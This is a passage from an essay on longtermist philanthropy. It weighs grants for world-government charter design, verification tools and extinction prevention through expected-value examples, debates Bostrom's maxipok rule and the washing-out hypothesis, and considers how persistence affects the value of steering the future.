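At *p* = 60%, charter design is worth 5.2, slightly more than the shared work. Suppose that a finished charter makes governments a little more willing to unite and raises *p* by a tenth of a percentage point. If a lasting world government would be 500 units worse than many lasting powers, this increase reduces the value of charter design by 0.5, to 4.7, and the foundation should choose the shared work. A change in the odds too small for anyone to measure can therefore reverse the decision, so even a foundation that only wants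 to prepare for a world government has to consider whether one would be good.

The problem is most serious for grants meant to stop harmful competition. Global institutions that can ban practices nobody wants could help prevent an evolutionary future, but Assadi warns that moving towards a world government increases the risk of global tyranny. He suggests that multilateral coordination may be a more promising aim. That seems right for agreements that members can leave, but coordination that even the most powerful member couldn't leave would amount to a singleton, with much the same risk of tyranny. Funding joint inspections is therefore safer than funding a joint army, although it would do less to restrain a great power determined to cheat.

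### Grants that can do harm in the other future

The payoffs in the example are all positive, so the worst mistake is to choose a grant that does little good. But some real grants would help in one future and do harm in the other. For example, a register of every advanced AI chip could let rival powers check that they were all keeping to a treaty. Under a world dictatorship, the same register would let the government find any AI system it didn't control.

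If the payoff from verification tools under a lasting world government were −3 instead of 2, their expected payoff would be 6 − 9*p*, and they would beat the shared work only if *p* was below 11%, rather than 25%. A foundation that considers world government fairly unlikely should therefore still ask what such a government would do with the tools.

Inspectors can reduce the harm by using equipment that reports only whether a country has broken a limit, and by keeping the detailed records in several countries. A world government could eventually seize those records, but it would not start out with a complete map of its opponents' computers.

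Charter design can have the same problem in reverse. Work on how a central authority could overrule its members might improve a world government that was coming anyway. But if many powers were going to last, it might convince some of them that their rivals planned to dominate them.

### When a strong default leaves little to change

A likely danger is not necessarily a good one to spend money on. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, uses "value erosion" for the possible existential risk from an evolutionary future, in which competition permanently destroys most of what the future could have been worth. Assadi defines the tractability of this risk as the difference that a serious effort would make:

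*T* = P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given the best reasonable effort)

He suspects that *T* is small compared with the same figure for more immediate risks. Value erosion is most worrying if competition shapes history regardless of what leaders decide, and in that case a foundation's decisions probably won't change much either.

Suppose there are two possibilities. If competition is overwhelming, the chance of value erosion is 80% and effort makes no difference. If leaders have real influence, the chance is 10% and effort lowers it to 6%. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely should put the risk at 45% and *T* at 2 percentage points. If new evidence makes that person 90% sure that competition is overwhelming, the risk rises to 73% but *T* falls to 0.4 points, so money spent on the problem does a fifth as much good.

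The same reasoning applies to preventing a world government. If Wendt is right that the structure of the international system leads to a world state, campaigns against one will probably fail. But a strong tendency towards either future doesn't settle its details, such as who gets a vote in a world government, whether people can leave it, or whether many separate powers have a hotline. A strong tendency is therefore a better reason to stop trying to change *p* than to stop trying to improve the future that is coming.

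### Should preventing extinction come first?

All these grants assume that steering is worth funding, though a foundation could instead spend everything on preventing extinction. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok, that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could escape would be such a catastrophe, and an evolutionary future might be one too. The rule therefore supports some steering, but it gives no weight to making an acceptable future better.

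Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, argues against the rule. It divides the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we avoid one. If an action changes them from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the gain is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Maxipok is based only on the part that comes from changing *P*. In the paper's main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 1, the gain in safety is 0.01 and the loss in quality is 0.05. Following maxipok would mean choosing the world government, even though this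 lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04.

The example's result depends on its numbers. If the risk without a world government were 10%, accepting one would raise the expected value from 0.90 to 0.95. So the paper shows only that people should weigh the danger against what they would give up to remove it, not that they should refuse a world government in a dangerous world.

Maxipok would be a better guide if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it. One is that any decent civilisation might gradually discover what is good and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments about it. Another is that most surviving civilisations might get close to the best possible future because there may be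 a fairly low limit to how good a future can be. But there seems to be no similar limit to how bad a future can be, so some terrible futures could still be much worse than others.

Finally, the best way to use resources might be a thousand times better than almost any other. A civilisation would then create either enormous value or, by comparison, almost none. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that different groups may control different resources. If only some groups put their resources to the best use, the value of the future could fall anywhere in between.

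That reply is much stronger if many powers last. A single government that used everything for one purpose could make the future all or nothing, as Dichotomy claims. Choosing the wrong purpose would then be an existential catastrophe, so a foundation following maxipok would support work on the government's founding values. With several lasting powers, a foundation could make the future slightly better without preventing any catastrophe. For example, it could help a power that uses resources well to get 21% of all resources instead of 20%.

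A reader of *Against Maxipok* objects that division among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy, because their differences would average out. If each group controls an equal share and has an independent 50% chance of using it well, the total share used well typically differs from 50% by about 25 percentage points with four groups, but by only half a point with 10,000. The reader concludes that extinction before the division would be the main worry.

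But a predictable average can still be worth raising. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, increasing the share used well from 50% to 51% is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 1.8 percentage points. Influencing thousands of separate groups might be very hard, but it would be easier if many of them shared a constitution, a religion or the same AI advisers.

Other replies defend maxipok as a practical rule. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so one case where it fails doesn't show that another rule would work better. One critic suggests that most ways of permanently missing the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the best futures' value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. Another points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This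 gives maxipok a practical advantage in a world of many powers, although it is also most likely to miss smaller improvements there.

### Do effects short of extinction fade?

A separate argument for putting extinction first is that extinction is permanent, while almost everything else people do eventually stops mattering. If an improvement has a 1% chance of being lost each century, it has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000.

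Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, call this the washing-out hypothesis. They accept it for many decisions but think there are exceptions. A "persistent state" is a condition of the world that would probably last for an extremely long time once it began. If the world might soon enter one of several such states, a grant that makes a better one more likely has effects that won't fade quickly. Their clearest example is extinction and survival, and others include a world dictatorship that AI makes permanent.

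Some critics apply the objection to extinction as well. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that we can't justifiably believe that anything we could do now will have more than a negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He thinks we can't even justifiably guess whether human extinction would do more harm than good over that time. If he is right, a foundation can't rely on effects in the very distant future to justify either preventing extinction or steering, and should compare them over a shorter period.

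Preventing extinction now has enormous long-term value only if the risk later falls, just as steering does only if its effects persist. *The Time of Perils* illustrates the point about extinction with Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk this century. If the risk stayed that high, civilisation would survive another five full centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise the average only to six.

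In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, Forethought's MacAskill adds that our extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If no species did, there might be about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region. These very rough guesses leave about a one in four chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing human extinction would be worth only about a quarter as much as it first appears.

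An AI takeover would probably still leave a civilisation, but one run by AI. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must think that human control would lead to a better civilisation. That is a judgement about the quality of the future, so it is hard to make it while insisting that nobody can predict the effects of trying to steer the future. A sceptic could still reply that AI control differs far more from human control than one human government does from another.

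### How much depends on persistence

An earlier draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper contained a rough calculation of what steering might be worth, which the critical blog post *Against Longtermism* quotes. It assumes a 1% chance of a world government within a century, and $1 billion of grants that would improve the average future life under it by 0.1%. There is a 0.1% chance that this improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. With a quadrillion future lives at stake, each $10,000 does as much good as saving

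10¹⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 ÷ 100,000 = 100 lives

The same money spent on malaria nets would save about three lives. MichaelA notes that steering is therefore only about 30 times as good as malaria nets in this example, which leaves little margin for error. The draft's equivalent figure for AI safety was 100,000 lives, assuming that $1 billion would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%.

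But that gap comes mostly from the assumptions. If the chance of a world government were 7%, as in the Metaculus forecast, and the improvement had a 10% chance of lasting, the result would be 70,000 lives. Most of the increase comes from persistence. *Against Longtermism* objects that such probabilities are invented, while the figures for malaria nets come from careful measurement. That is a good reason not to treat 100 or 70,000 as an estimate. The calculation still shows that a funder of charter design should worry more about whether the charter would last than about small changes in *p*.

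A lasting world government could preserve its charter, good or bad, and many powers could preserve their own improvements if they had strong defences or unbreakable treaties. Without either, competition among those powers would tend to remove any improvement that put its owner at a disadvantage. The fading objection is most convincing in that case, so a foundation that expects this outcome should concentrate on survival and on the defences and agreements that would allow other improvements to last.
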